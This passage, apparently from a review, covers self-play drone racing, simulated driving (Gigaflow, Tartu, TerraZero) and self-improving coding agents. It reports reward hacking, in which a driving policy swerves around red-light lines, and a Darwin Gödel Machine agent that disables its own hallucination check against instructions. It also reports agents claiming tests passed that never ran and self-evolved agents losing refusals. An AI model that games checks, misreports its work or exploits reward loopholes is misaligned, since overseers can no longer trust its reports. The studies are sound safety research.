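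Autonomous drones won every race against Schaepper. Their advantage came almost entirely from the first lap. When each flew alone, the policy's best first lap was 1.09 seconds faster than his, and its best total time was 1.04 seconds faster. The autonomous drones started from a hover, while he preferred to take off from a stand. Once both were at full speed, they were nearly equal, with best laps of 5.10 seconds for the policy and 5.19 for him.

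Schaepper completed every run when he flew alone but little more than half of the race distance against the drones. He explained that falling behind at the start pushes a pilot to take more risks, and that a dense group of drones is hard to overtake. The policy has no comparable reason to take more risks when it is behind, because its reward barely depends on its place in the race. Nine races with one pilot are too few to show how people in general react to such opponents.

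These races are also a limited test of safety around people. Schaepper's drone touched an autonomous drone in mid-air once, in a one-on-one race, and never in the four races with three autonomous drones. But he was usually behind them, so he had to avoid them more often than they had to avoid him. Geles and colleagues note that in a two-player race the risk of a collision almost disappears once the autonomous drone leads. Putting a slower human pilot in front would better test how well the autonomous drones avoid collisions.

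The two sides also had different information. Schaepper flew by the video from his drone's camera. For the autonomous drones, 42 cameras around the hall measured the position and speed of every drone up to 400 times a second, and a desktop computer used these measurements to control them. The autonomous drones could therefore track rivals behind them, which a pilot with a forward-facing camera cannot see. During training, the researchers added measurement noise and hid opponents at random, which gave the policy some practice with missing information. A drone that relied on its own camera would lose sight of its rivals far more often, and it would also have to fly outside this hall and on tracks other than the study's single circuit.

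## Driving learned from simulated traffic

Unlike racing drones, which compete with a few rivals for the same goal, drivers on a road have different destinations. Everyone loses from a crash, so each driver has to coordinate with strangers while pursuing its own goal. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe training a driving policy at Apple by self-play alone, in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human drivers.

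### One policy for every road user

Every moving car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in Gigaflow runs the same policy network. At the start of each episode, the simulator gives each road user a size, a destination and a set of reward weights, all drawn at random. Reaching the destination or a waypoint on the route earns 1 point. There are penalties for crashing, leaving the road, running a red light, driving against the traffic and accelerating harshly. For a crash, the formula is

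penalty = collision weight + 0.1 × speed in metres per second

The collision weight lies between 0 and 3. In a crash at 10 metres per second, a driver with a weight of 3 loses 4 points, while a driver with a weight of 0 loses only 1, which it can earn back at the next waypoint. The weight for red lights lies between 0 and 1, so a driver with a weight near 0 has almost no reason to stop at them.

The network receives its own driver's weights as inputs and learns the whole range of driving styles. Changing these inputs after training can make a car cautious or aggressive. But no driver can see another's weights or destination, so each must cope with cars that may not stop. The researchers also made up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles, and made up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. This extends domain randomisation to the behaviour of other drivers.

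Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It cost under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total. Most of this driving was uneventful, so the researchers discarded the roughly 80 per cent of simulated steps in which the driver's action turned out no better or worse than expected. This more than doubled the training speed.

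Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After about 3 million km of simulated driving, cars in the far lane still sometimes failed to merge. After about 90 million km, all of them merged reliably.

The researchers also had to keep the policy from learning to run red lights. In reinforcement learning, a reward usually counts for slightly less the later it arrives, so a long red light gives even a driver that otherwise obeys the law a reason to run it. They therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds, and the policy still waited at the longer ones in the benchmarks.

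### Three benchmarks without benchmark training

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three benchmarks made by other groups. CARLA is a driving simulator whose test routes include staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. nuPlan and Waymax start from scenes that sensor-equipped cars recorded in real cities. They compared the policy with earlier ones, most of which had been trained or designed for the benchmark they were tested on.

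| Benchmark | Measure | Gigaflow | Best earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, testing routes | Driving score out of 100 | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | Driving score out of 100 | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | Score out of 100 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Scenes with a collision (%) | 0.43 | 4.59 |

The policy had not trained on any benchmark's scenes, but its eight training maps came from CARLA and were stretched and reflected into 128 variants, so only nuPlan and Waymax tested it on unfamiliar road networks. The benchmarks also score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score does not account for red-light violations.

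The researchers reviewed every collision in nuPlan and Waymax. They blamed the policy for none of the 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenes and for five of the 187 in Waymax's 44,097. Most of the others happened because a scene began with two road users already overlapping, or because a car controlled by the benchmark drove into the policy's car. The researchers made these judgements themselves, but they published videos of the failures. In Waymax, even the recorded human drives register collisions in 0.61 per cent of scenes, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between drivers this good.

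### What "real-world" means in these tests

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that the policy did well in recorded real-world scenarios among human drivers. However, no person is driving once a nuPlan or Waymax scene starts. The road layout and starting positions come from real recordings, as do errors such as missing traffic lights and obstacles that appear at the last moment. Each scene lasts 8 to 14 seconds and covers less than 100 metres.

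| Test | Who controls the other cars | How they respond |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Hand-written rules | They brake and change lanes |
| nuPlan | Intelligent Driver Model, along the centre of a lane | They adjust their speed only |
| Waymax | Intelligent Driver Model, along the path a person drove | They adjust their speed only |
| Gigaflow's long-distance test | Copies of the policy | They respond as the policy does |

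The *Intelligent Driver Model* is a formula for following the car in front:

acceleration = a × [1 − (speed ÷ desired speed)⁴ − (safe gap ÷ actual gap)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration. On an empty road, a car at half its desired speed accelerates at 94 per cent of the maximum. If the car is at the same speed but exactly the safe gap behind another car, the two subtracted terms add up to slightly more than 1, so it slows very gently. At half the safe gap, the last term is 4, so the car brakes at about three times a.

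A car that follows this formula keeps its distance, but it doesn't negotiate over who goes first or decide to let someone in. In Waymax, it also steers along its recorded path even if the policy's car is now in the way. nuPlan's pedestrians also follow their recorded paths, and four of the policy's 15 collisions there involved pedestrians who walked into its car. The results are good evidence that the policy can handle real road layouts and imperfect data, but much weaker evidence that it can drive among people, who react to what it does.

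### Seventeen years between incidents

The best-known result is from the long-distance test, where the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents (any collision or departure from the road). For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

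The simulated standard is stricter in that it counts every touch, while police reports miss many minor crashes. The test was otherwise much easier than a real road. All 50 drivers in each world were copies of the policy with their weights set for safety, so there were none of the reckless drivers from training. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and gave the traffic lights regular timings. They also made each car appear 10 cm larger on every side, so the others kept a wider distance. Every vehicle was at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so nothing on the road was the size of a pedestrian.

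The figure therefore measures how well careful copies of one driver avoid each other. That is useful for building a traffic simulator, which is the use the researchers propose. But in *Overcooked* and Hanabi, agents that did very well with their own copies failed with unfamiliar partners who did not share their conventions.

### A similar system for Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt at the University of Tartu to build a system like Gigaflow for eventual use in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. The researchers trained two networks, a transformer and a simpler design closer to Gigaflow's. They used PufferDrive, a publicly available simulator, with a detailed map of the city containing 436 km of lanes. Their rewards and random weights largely follow Gigaflow's.

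| | Gigaflow | Tartu, transformer | Tartu, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers in the network | 6 million | 0.64 million | 0.60 million |
| Simulated driving experience (years) | 9,500 | 57 | 630 |
| Training maps | Variants of CARLA's | Tartu | Tartu |
| CARLA testing routes, driving score | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| CARLA testing routes, share completed (%) | 97 | 84 | 56 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision (%) | 0.43 | 2.20 | 4.32 |

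The transformer scored low on CARLA mostly because it broke rules at traffic lights and stop signs and failed to finish routes. When stopped vehicles blocked the way to a waypoint, for example, it often took a wrong turn. Across three sets of CARLA routes, it hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did.

The policy had no reason to learn some of the rules it broke. The Tartu map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line. Give-way signs are far more common there, so the researchers did not penalise cars for driving across these lines. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 per cent, the car had no one to give way to. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14 per cent it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

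Sisask and colleagues also found that random weights produce varied drivers, mainly at the reckless end of the range. In 49 per cent of collisions late in training, one of the cars had a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only about a fifth of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a careless one.

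### Getting around a red light

The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by the transformer. About 84 per cent of them occurred because training and CARLA define a violation differently. In training, a car loses points if any part of it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that crossed the line in time but had not fully entered the junction when the light changed.

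The other 16 per cent, or about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The training simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that leads into the junction, but not across the oncoming lane. The policy learned to swerve around the line into the oncoming lane and drive through the junction on red without losing any points.

Unlike box surfing in hide-and-seek, this trick would also work outside the simulator, because a real car can drive around a stop line. The loophole is in the reward, so a policy that transfers better to a real vehicle would keep the habit more reliably. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for being in the junction while the light is red. They note that Gigaflow ran very few red lights although, as far as they can tell, its reward for traffic lights was very similar, and they have no explanation for the difference.

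### Who gives way?

Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters on the Tartu map to test whether the transformer had learned priority rules. In each, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. The same policy drove both cars, which would have collided if each had kept a constant speed.

There were no collisions, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. When the researchers repeated the test with the stop lines hidden from the policy, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 cases. The policy had evidently learned to decide who goes first from other cues, such as the cars' positions and speeds.

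That works between copies, but a person on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait. If the policy pulls out because a copy of itself would give way, it depends on the person to brake. Nobody tested this with people, but the CARLA results include similar failures. Two of the transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop. In other cases, it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one. Both braked, and neither moved again.

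Its behaviour towards pedestrians was also inconsistent. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14 per cent, drove behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and cut in front in 15 per cent. Driving behind pedestrians avoids a collision but may not reassure them.

Other tests went better. In 127 of 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, it moved to the correct lane in time. The reward included no term for turning from a particular lane.

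Sisask and colleagues' results show that a policy can avoid collisions with its copies while largely ignoring the signs that people rely on. They do not show that Gigaflow has the same faults, because the staged encounters were not run with Gigaflow's policy. The study aimed to prepare for driving in Tartu, not to repeat Gigaflow exactly. Its networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, had far less simulated experience and trained on different roads. Larger networks made little difference in early trials, but Sisask and colleagues still name longer training and larger networks as one way to improve.

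### Half an hour of human driving

One way to teach a policy human conventions is to give it examples. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how many it needs. They first trained a small network to imitate recorded drivers. They then froze it and trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for behaving differently from the imitator:

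quantity to minimise = usual self-play loss + λ × difference from the imitator

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference is an average over the situations that the new policy gets into, including many that the recordings don't contain. Every car in training runs the new policy, so making it drive more like a human also makes the other cars it trains with drive more like humans.

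The reward was much simpler than Gigaflow's. A car got +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training covered about 63 years of driving and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The researchers then tested the policy in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes in which every other road user followed its recorded path without reacting. They separated collisions that the policy caused from others, such as a recorded car hitting it from behind. They also tested the policy among copies of itself.

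| Training | Human driving used | Collisions the policy caused, recorded traffic (%) | Left the road, recorded traffic (%) | Collisions among copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Self-play with imitator | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Self-play with imitator | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Self-play with imitator | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Self-play with imitator | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
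| Imitation only (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

Anchoring the self-play policy to thirty minutes of recordings reduced the collisions it caused by two thirds, and more data made little difference. SMART, a leading imitation method, caused collisions in 12.5 per cent of scenes when trained on the same half hour. But the anchored policy left the road more than twice as often as plain self-play. If no scene had both kinds of failure, the share of scenes with either one fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent.

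The collisions that a policy anchored to human data still caused were less severe. Of these, 2.0 per cent changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 23.3 per cent of those caused by the plain self-play policy.

The anchored policy also drove more like a person. A standard realism score, which compares the speeds, distances and positions of simulated road users with those in recordings, rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data. SMART drove most like people on this measure, scoring 0.755, but it was not the safest. Plain self-play differed from people mostly by hurrying. Its cars finished their trips in an average of 3.8 seconds, against 6.4 seconds for the anchored policy, which kept larger gaps and gave way more often. Points earned later count for less, and the simple reward did not penalise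 speed.

Besides the half hour of recordings, the study used human data to build its training scenes, whose road layouts, starting positions and destinations came from recordings collected by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The test scenes came from the same collection, so the study does not show that half an hour of recordings from one city would help in another country. The study also compares against self-play with a very simple reward, so it does not measure how much human data would improve Gigaflow's policy.

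Recorded traffic has another weakness as a stand-in for people, which is that its cars never react. Such cars are easy to learn to avoid, so a low collision rate among them may not carry over to cars that do react. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against recorded traffic. These policies caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with recorded traffic, better than any policy in the table, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of scenes with their own copies. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies' rate also rose, to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

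### TerraZero: more variety instead of human examples

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) developed *TerraZero* at Applied Intuition, an autonomous-vehicle software company, and report strong results without any human demonstrations. TerraZero takes real road layouts from recorded data but fills them with its own simulated traffic. Besides copies of the policy, a scene can contain cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model in a cautious or assertive mode, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. The reward largely follows Gigaflow's, with random weights for each driver.

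With the added road users, the policy cannot rely on everyone else sharing its conventions. These road users also resemble the traffic in the tests. TerraZero scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8, but its training included nuPlan's road layouts and cars driven by the same formula as nuPlan's traffic. Gigaflow's training included neither, so the 0.4-point difference is weak evidence about which training method is better.

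The result on InterPlan, a benchmark that alters nuPlan scenes to include rare hazards such as roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers, is more impressive. TerraZero scored 70.87 on the standard set of 80 scenes, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner, which was hand-written. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the similarity between these hazards and the ones TerraZero trained with. The result shows that practising rare events in simulation helps when designers know which events to include. The researchers used the same network for both benchmarks but adjusted its reward weights for each.

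TerraZero, trained without human examples, still drives differently from people. On the 2023 edition of the realism test, it scored 0.632 and Gigaflow scored 0.619. Both scores are only a little over halfway between the 0.501 of a policy that never moves and the 0.722 of recorded human driving. On the 2024 edition, whose scores are not comparable with those from 2023, TerraZero's vehicles scored 0.740, almost the same as the 0.741 of SPACeR, a self-play method anchored to a large model of human driving. TerraZero's pedestrians and cyclists scored 0.688, compared with 0.729 for SPACeR's.

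The policy transferred well between cities. Wu and colleagues trained a version only on American roads and tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It scored 0.747 for realism there, compared with 0.748 for a version whose training included Singapore. The policy's map includes each lane's direction, so it can follow the lanes without knowing which side of the road people use. A version trained on five artificial CARLA towns also came within about 0.01 of the best average realism score across all the test locations. Each of these results is based on only about 100 scenes.

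### No test on a real car

None of these four studies tested a policy in a real car, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no published test of a self-play driving policy on a full-size car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they worked entirely in simulation and that claims about the physical world would require further methods. Cornelisse and colleagues call transfer to the road an open question, and Wu and colleagues list it as future work. Policies trained in simulation have flown real racing drones, but in halls where external cameras measured every drone's position.

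In all four studies, the policy receives a map of the lanes and a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds. A real car has to produce that list from its own sensors, which miss objects behind walls and parked vans and sometimes give wrong readings for the objects they detect. Gigaflow adds some noise and shows each driver only its 20 nearest neighbours, but it does not remove those that would be hidden from the driver's view. Sisask and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a perfect map for a single city, but not perfect detection.

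The car's response to steering and braking is another obstacle. When Sisask and colleagues first moved their policies from PufferDrive to CARLA, the cars steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. The policies coped only after training with hidden random changes of up to 10 per cent in how strongly a car responds to steering and acceleration. Both PufferDrive and CARLA are simulators, and a real car adds worn tyres, wet roads and a suspension that neither fully models. The researchers still intend to drive in Tartu, but they consider their policies' collision and off-road rates too high for real traffic.

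## Coding agents that evolve their own software

A *coding agent* is a language model combined with an ordinary program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Because that program is itself software, an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at improving itself, whereas a driving policy cannot change the simulator it learns in or the program that trains it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested such self-improvement by evolving the agent's program and leaving the language model unchanged.

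The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for an AI that rewrites its own code only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks instead.

### The archive and the choice of parents

The system starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each iteration then has five steps:

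1. Choose a parent. The system draws an agent at random from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. Find a weakness. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's program.
3. Change the code. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own program, which becomes the child.
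4. Test. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets about 50 more.
5. Store. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

where the score is the share of tasks solved. For an archive of three agents, this gives:

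| Score (%) | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.10 | 24 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.27 | 65 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 11 |

Another agent is more likely than the best one to be chosen as a parent here, because the system has already built on the best one four times. A mediocre variant can still have offspring, as in MAP-Elites, but this archive keeps every working agent, while MAP-Elites keeps only the best of each type. The agents cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

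### What the search gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems that users reported in real Python projects, and solving one may require changes to several files. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages.

After 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is the better estimate, because the search partly selects agents that happen to do well on the tasks it uses. The SWE-bench result also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat too high. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

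The successful changes were the kind a human programmer might make. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and for replacing a short piece of text instead of the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best one.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them in turn:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, search tasks (%) |
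|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, builds only on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change weakened every later agent. The archive also kept agents that scored lower than their parents, including two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent.

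In the third version, agents still evolved but never modified themselves. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so at most 11 of the complete system's 30 points came from better agents writing better changes. Those 11 points are the study's evidence for self-improvement in the strict sense. The gap on Polyglot was similar and is unlikely to be due to chance, because three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

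### Moving an evolved agent to another language model

Evolution changed only ordinary code, so the result is easy to transfer to another language model. The researchers kept the evolved program and replaced the model it calls.

| Benchmark | Language model doing the tasks | Starting agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
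| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well, and it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than the model it had evolved with. The agent evolved on Polyglot hardly transferred, with gains of about three tasks out of 225 for the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues conclude from both results that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot figures give that conclusion little support. Both Claude models started at more than twice o3-mini's score, so the evolved program may mostly have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that they did not share.

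Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 per cent of the agent evolved there. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, up from 20.0 per cent before evolution. Polyglot tasks mostly involve a single file, so tools for working across a large project gave agents little advantage during that search.

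Transfer between programming languages went better. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did nearly as well in the other languages as one evolved on all of them.

Such gains may shrink as language models improve. The researchers note that recent models need simpler surrounding programs on current coding benchmarks, but expect tools, external memory and parallel attempts to remain useful for harder work.

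### A perfect score without a repair

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault instead of raising a coding score. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported results from tools it had not used. It might claim, for example, that all the tests had passed when it had run none. An automatic check looked for these false reports while each agent worked on three tasks, and the highest possible score was 2.

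The search ran for 150 iterations. One agent scored 1.67 with real countermeasures, such as deleting invented tool results from its output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had left the fault in place and changed its own record-keeping so that the check could no longer detect it, even though its instructions ruled out that kind of change.

Choosing by score alone would have selected the agent that defeated the check. GenProg's empty list passed its tests in a similar way, but it exploited an existing gap, while this agent disabled part of the measurement. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which they report made such cases less common but did not prevent them.

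The archive records every change, so the researchers could trace how the agent had reached its score. All the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits. The researchers monitored the agents' performance and code changes, and on that basis report no harmful or malicious behaviour. Coding benchmarks would not show whether an agent had become more willing to carry out a harmful request.

### Agents that share what they have learned

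In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful tool discovered in one branch of the family tree cannot reach another branch unless an agent there invents it again. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, remove this barrier by choosing two parents at a time and letting them learn from each other. The system picks the two agents with the highest values of

success rate × √novelty

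Novelty measures how much the tasks an agent solves differ from those solved by its four most similar agents. If an agent solves 60 per cent of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.04, its value is 0.12. An agent that solves 50 per cent with a novelty of 0.09 has a value of 0.15, so it ranks higher.

Both parents then receive the same records of each parent's past code changes and its attempt at a task it failed. Each parent uses these records to modify its own program. Unlike in population-based training, an agent can adopt another's idea and keep the rest of its own program.

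Weng and colleagues compared this method with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced the same number of agents. With sharing, scores reached 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench, against 56.7 without it, and 88.3 per cent on Polyglot, against 68.3. The SWE-bench score started at 20.0 per cent, but both methods switched to a stronger language model partway through, so better agent design explains only part of the rise. The comparison between the methods is sounder because both switched at the same stage.

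The agents' code supports the idea that sharing helped. The researchers identified nine important new tools, and the best agent from the sharing method had eight of them. The best agent from the comparison method had five, although other agents in its archive had discovered the missing four. The sharing method's best agent also beat the starting agent with every GPT and Claude model tested. The researchers attribute this to the evolved changes, which improved tools and working procedures instead of tailoring instructions to one model.

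*Group-Evolving Agents* still leaves most of the archive unused when it modifies an agent. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that in one run of this method, at least one agent in the population had solved nine tasks out of 60 that the best agent could not. Their own method picks a task for each parent. Before the parent's program changes, a language model compares how all the agents tested so far handled that task.

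In one example, the system compared 17 attempts at the same task. Six had solved it, ten had submitted nothing and one had changed only the tests. The comparison showed that more retries had not reliably prevented empty submissions. The system then inspected the parent's code and found that the agent could finish without checking that it had produced a solution, so the child received this check.

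With the same language models and starting program, this method scored 72.1 per cent on SWE-bench, against about 68.9 for the method of Weng and colleagues. On Polyglot, it scored 96.7 per cent, against about 90.8. Most of the tasks counted in each score were not used in the search, and the new method also scored higher on those tasks alone. Its best search score was higher in every run, but each method was run only twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. It also used 36 per cent less text from the language models on SWE-bench and 59 per cent less on Polyglot.

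Yan and colleagues also describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores a possible parent partly by how well its descendants perform, but shares no experience. All these methods select agents for their ability to solve coding tasks, so a change that makes an agent less safe lowers its chance of being selected only if it also makes the agent worse at coding.

### Safety losses from pursuing a score

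An agent can also improve itself without producing a population of variants. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, calls a coding agent self-evolving if it turns its experience into lasting updates that improve its performance. These updates may change its stored material, its design or the weights of its language model.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined what such updates do to safety. They use the word *misevolution* for cases where an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. They studied four routes by which an agent can change:

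- its language model, through further training on tasks the agent generates;
- its memory of earlier work;
- its tools, which it can write or download;
- its workflow, the sequence of steps and model calls it uses to produce an answer.

The clearest case of selection is an experiment with a program called AFlow. It started with a workflow that wrote a single answer, then generated and tested variants for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems. When researchers gave the best variant requests for harmful code, it refused 5.6 per cent of them, compared with 36.3 per cent for the original workflow.

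The winning workflow wrote three answers independently and combined them into one, and nothing in it looked dangerous. The combining step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which helps with ordinary problems but makes responses to harmful requests more harmful. The search had tested only ordinary problems, so this loss of safety did not affect the score. Similarly, the evolved predators in the opening section could lose the ability to avoid walls and still catch their prey. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also learned to make several attempts and choose among them, so they may have the same problem.

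The language model itself changes through training, without competition between variant agents. In one method, a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them, a form of self-improvement related to *SPIRAL*'s text games. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on tasks or data it had generated. When they followed two models through 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. The decline occurred even when the generated material contained nothing harmful. In a separate experiment, an agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites after training on tasks chosen to address its own failures.

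### Safety losses from accumulated experience

Memory can change an agent's behaviour without selection among variants or changes to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. They then compared its responses to requests for harmful code with and without these notes. The table also includes the workflow experiment and the results of adding a written safety reminder.

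| Change to the agent | Measure | Before (%) | After (%) | After, with reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The memory reminder was for the agent to treat its notes as references and make an independent decision. The workflow reminder was for the combining step to pay attention to safety. Both reminders helped, but neither restored the original level.

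A second experiment on memory used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a record of earlier actions and the ratings they had received, followed by a new request. If refunds had received high ratings, for instance, a customer-service agent might offer one that nobody had asked for. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose an action that had received high ratings but went against the interests of the user or the company. None of the models did so without the records.

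This behaviour resembles reward hacking, although no training algorithm had rewarded it. The language model inferred a bad rule from the examples it was given. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the result shows how models respond to misleading experience, not how often they would collect it. In a smaller simulation, an agent gathered its own experience from simulated customers, and its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and soon became much less safe.

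Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test on 11 newer models. The table shows the share of unsafe responses for four of them, without and then with the stored experience.

| Model | Sales (%) | Customer service (%) | Medicine (%) | Finance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
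| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Each area has only about ten cases, so a difference of 10 percentage points is about one case, but many of the changes are far larger. Once they had the stored experience, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in at least 90 per cent of customer service cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, so the effect is common but not inevitable.

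A written reminder reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100 per cent to zero but left those in customer service at 100 per cent. Two other models, Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS, did slightly worse in sales with the reminder.

### Tools that outlive their first use

A tool that is safe enough for one task may be unsafe for another. In one example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records. The agent later used the same tool on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

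To measure this, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, each a harmless task followed by one that called for more care. Averaged over eight models, the second task had an unsafe outcome in 65.5 per cent of cases. Some tools were faulty from the start, while others were sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using them. In the later tests by Liu and colleagues, between 24 and 56 per cent of outcomes were unsafe, depending on the model.

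Both studies also tested whether agents would reject software from public code collections when it contained hidden malicious code. In the first study, even the best model refused only 7.3 per cent of 371 cases. In the second, the models refused 5 to 18 per cent of cases.

Liu and colleagues report that no agent failed either tool test before self-evolution, but this is a weak baseline because an agent with no stored tools cannot reuse a bad one. The high failure rates with downloaded software mostly show that agents are poor at checking unfamiliar code. Any agent that installs software could have this problem, whether or not it evolves. In both studies, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed whether the agents had used their stored tools safely, so the exact percentages depend partly on its judgement.

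Reminding agents that downloaded code might be unsafe greatly reduced the failure rate for some of them. The rate fell from 95 to 3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86 to 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88 to 87 per cent for Kimi K2.

### Keeping agents safe as they change

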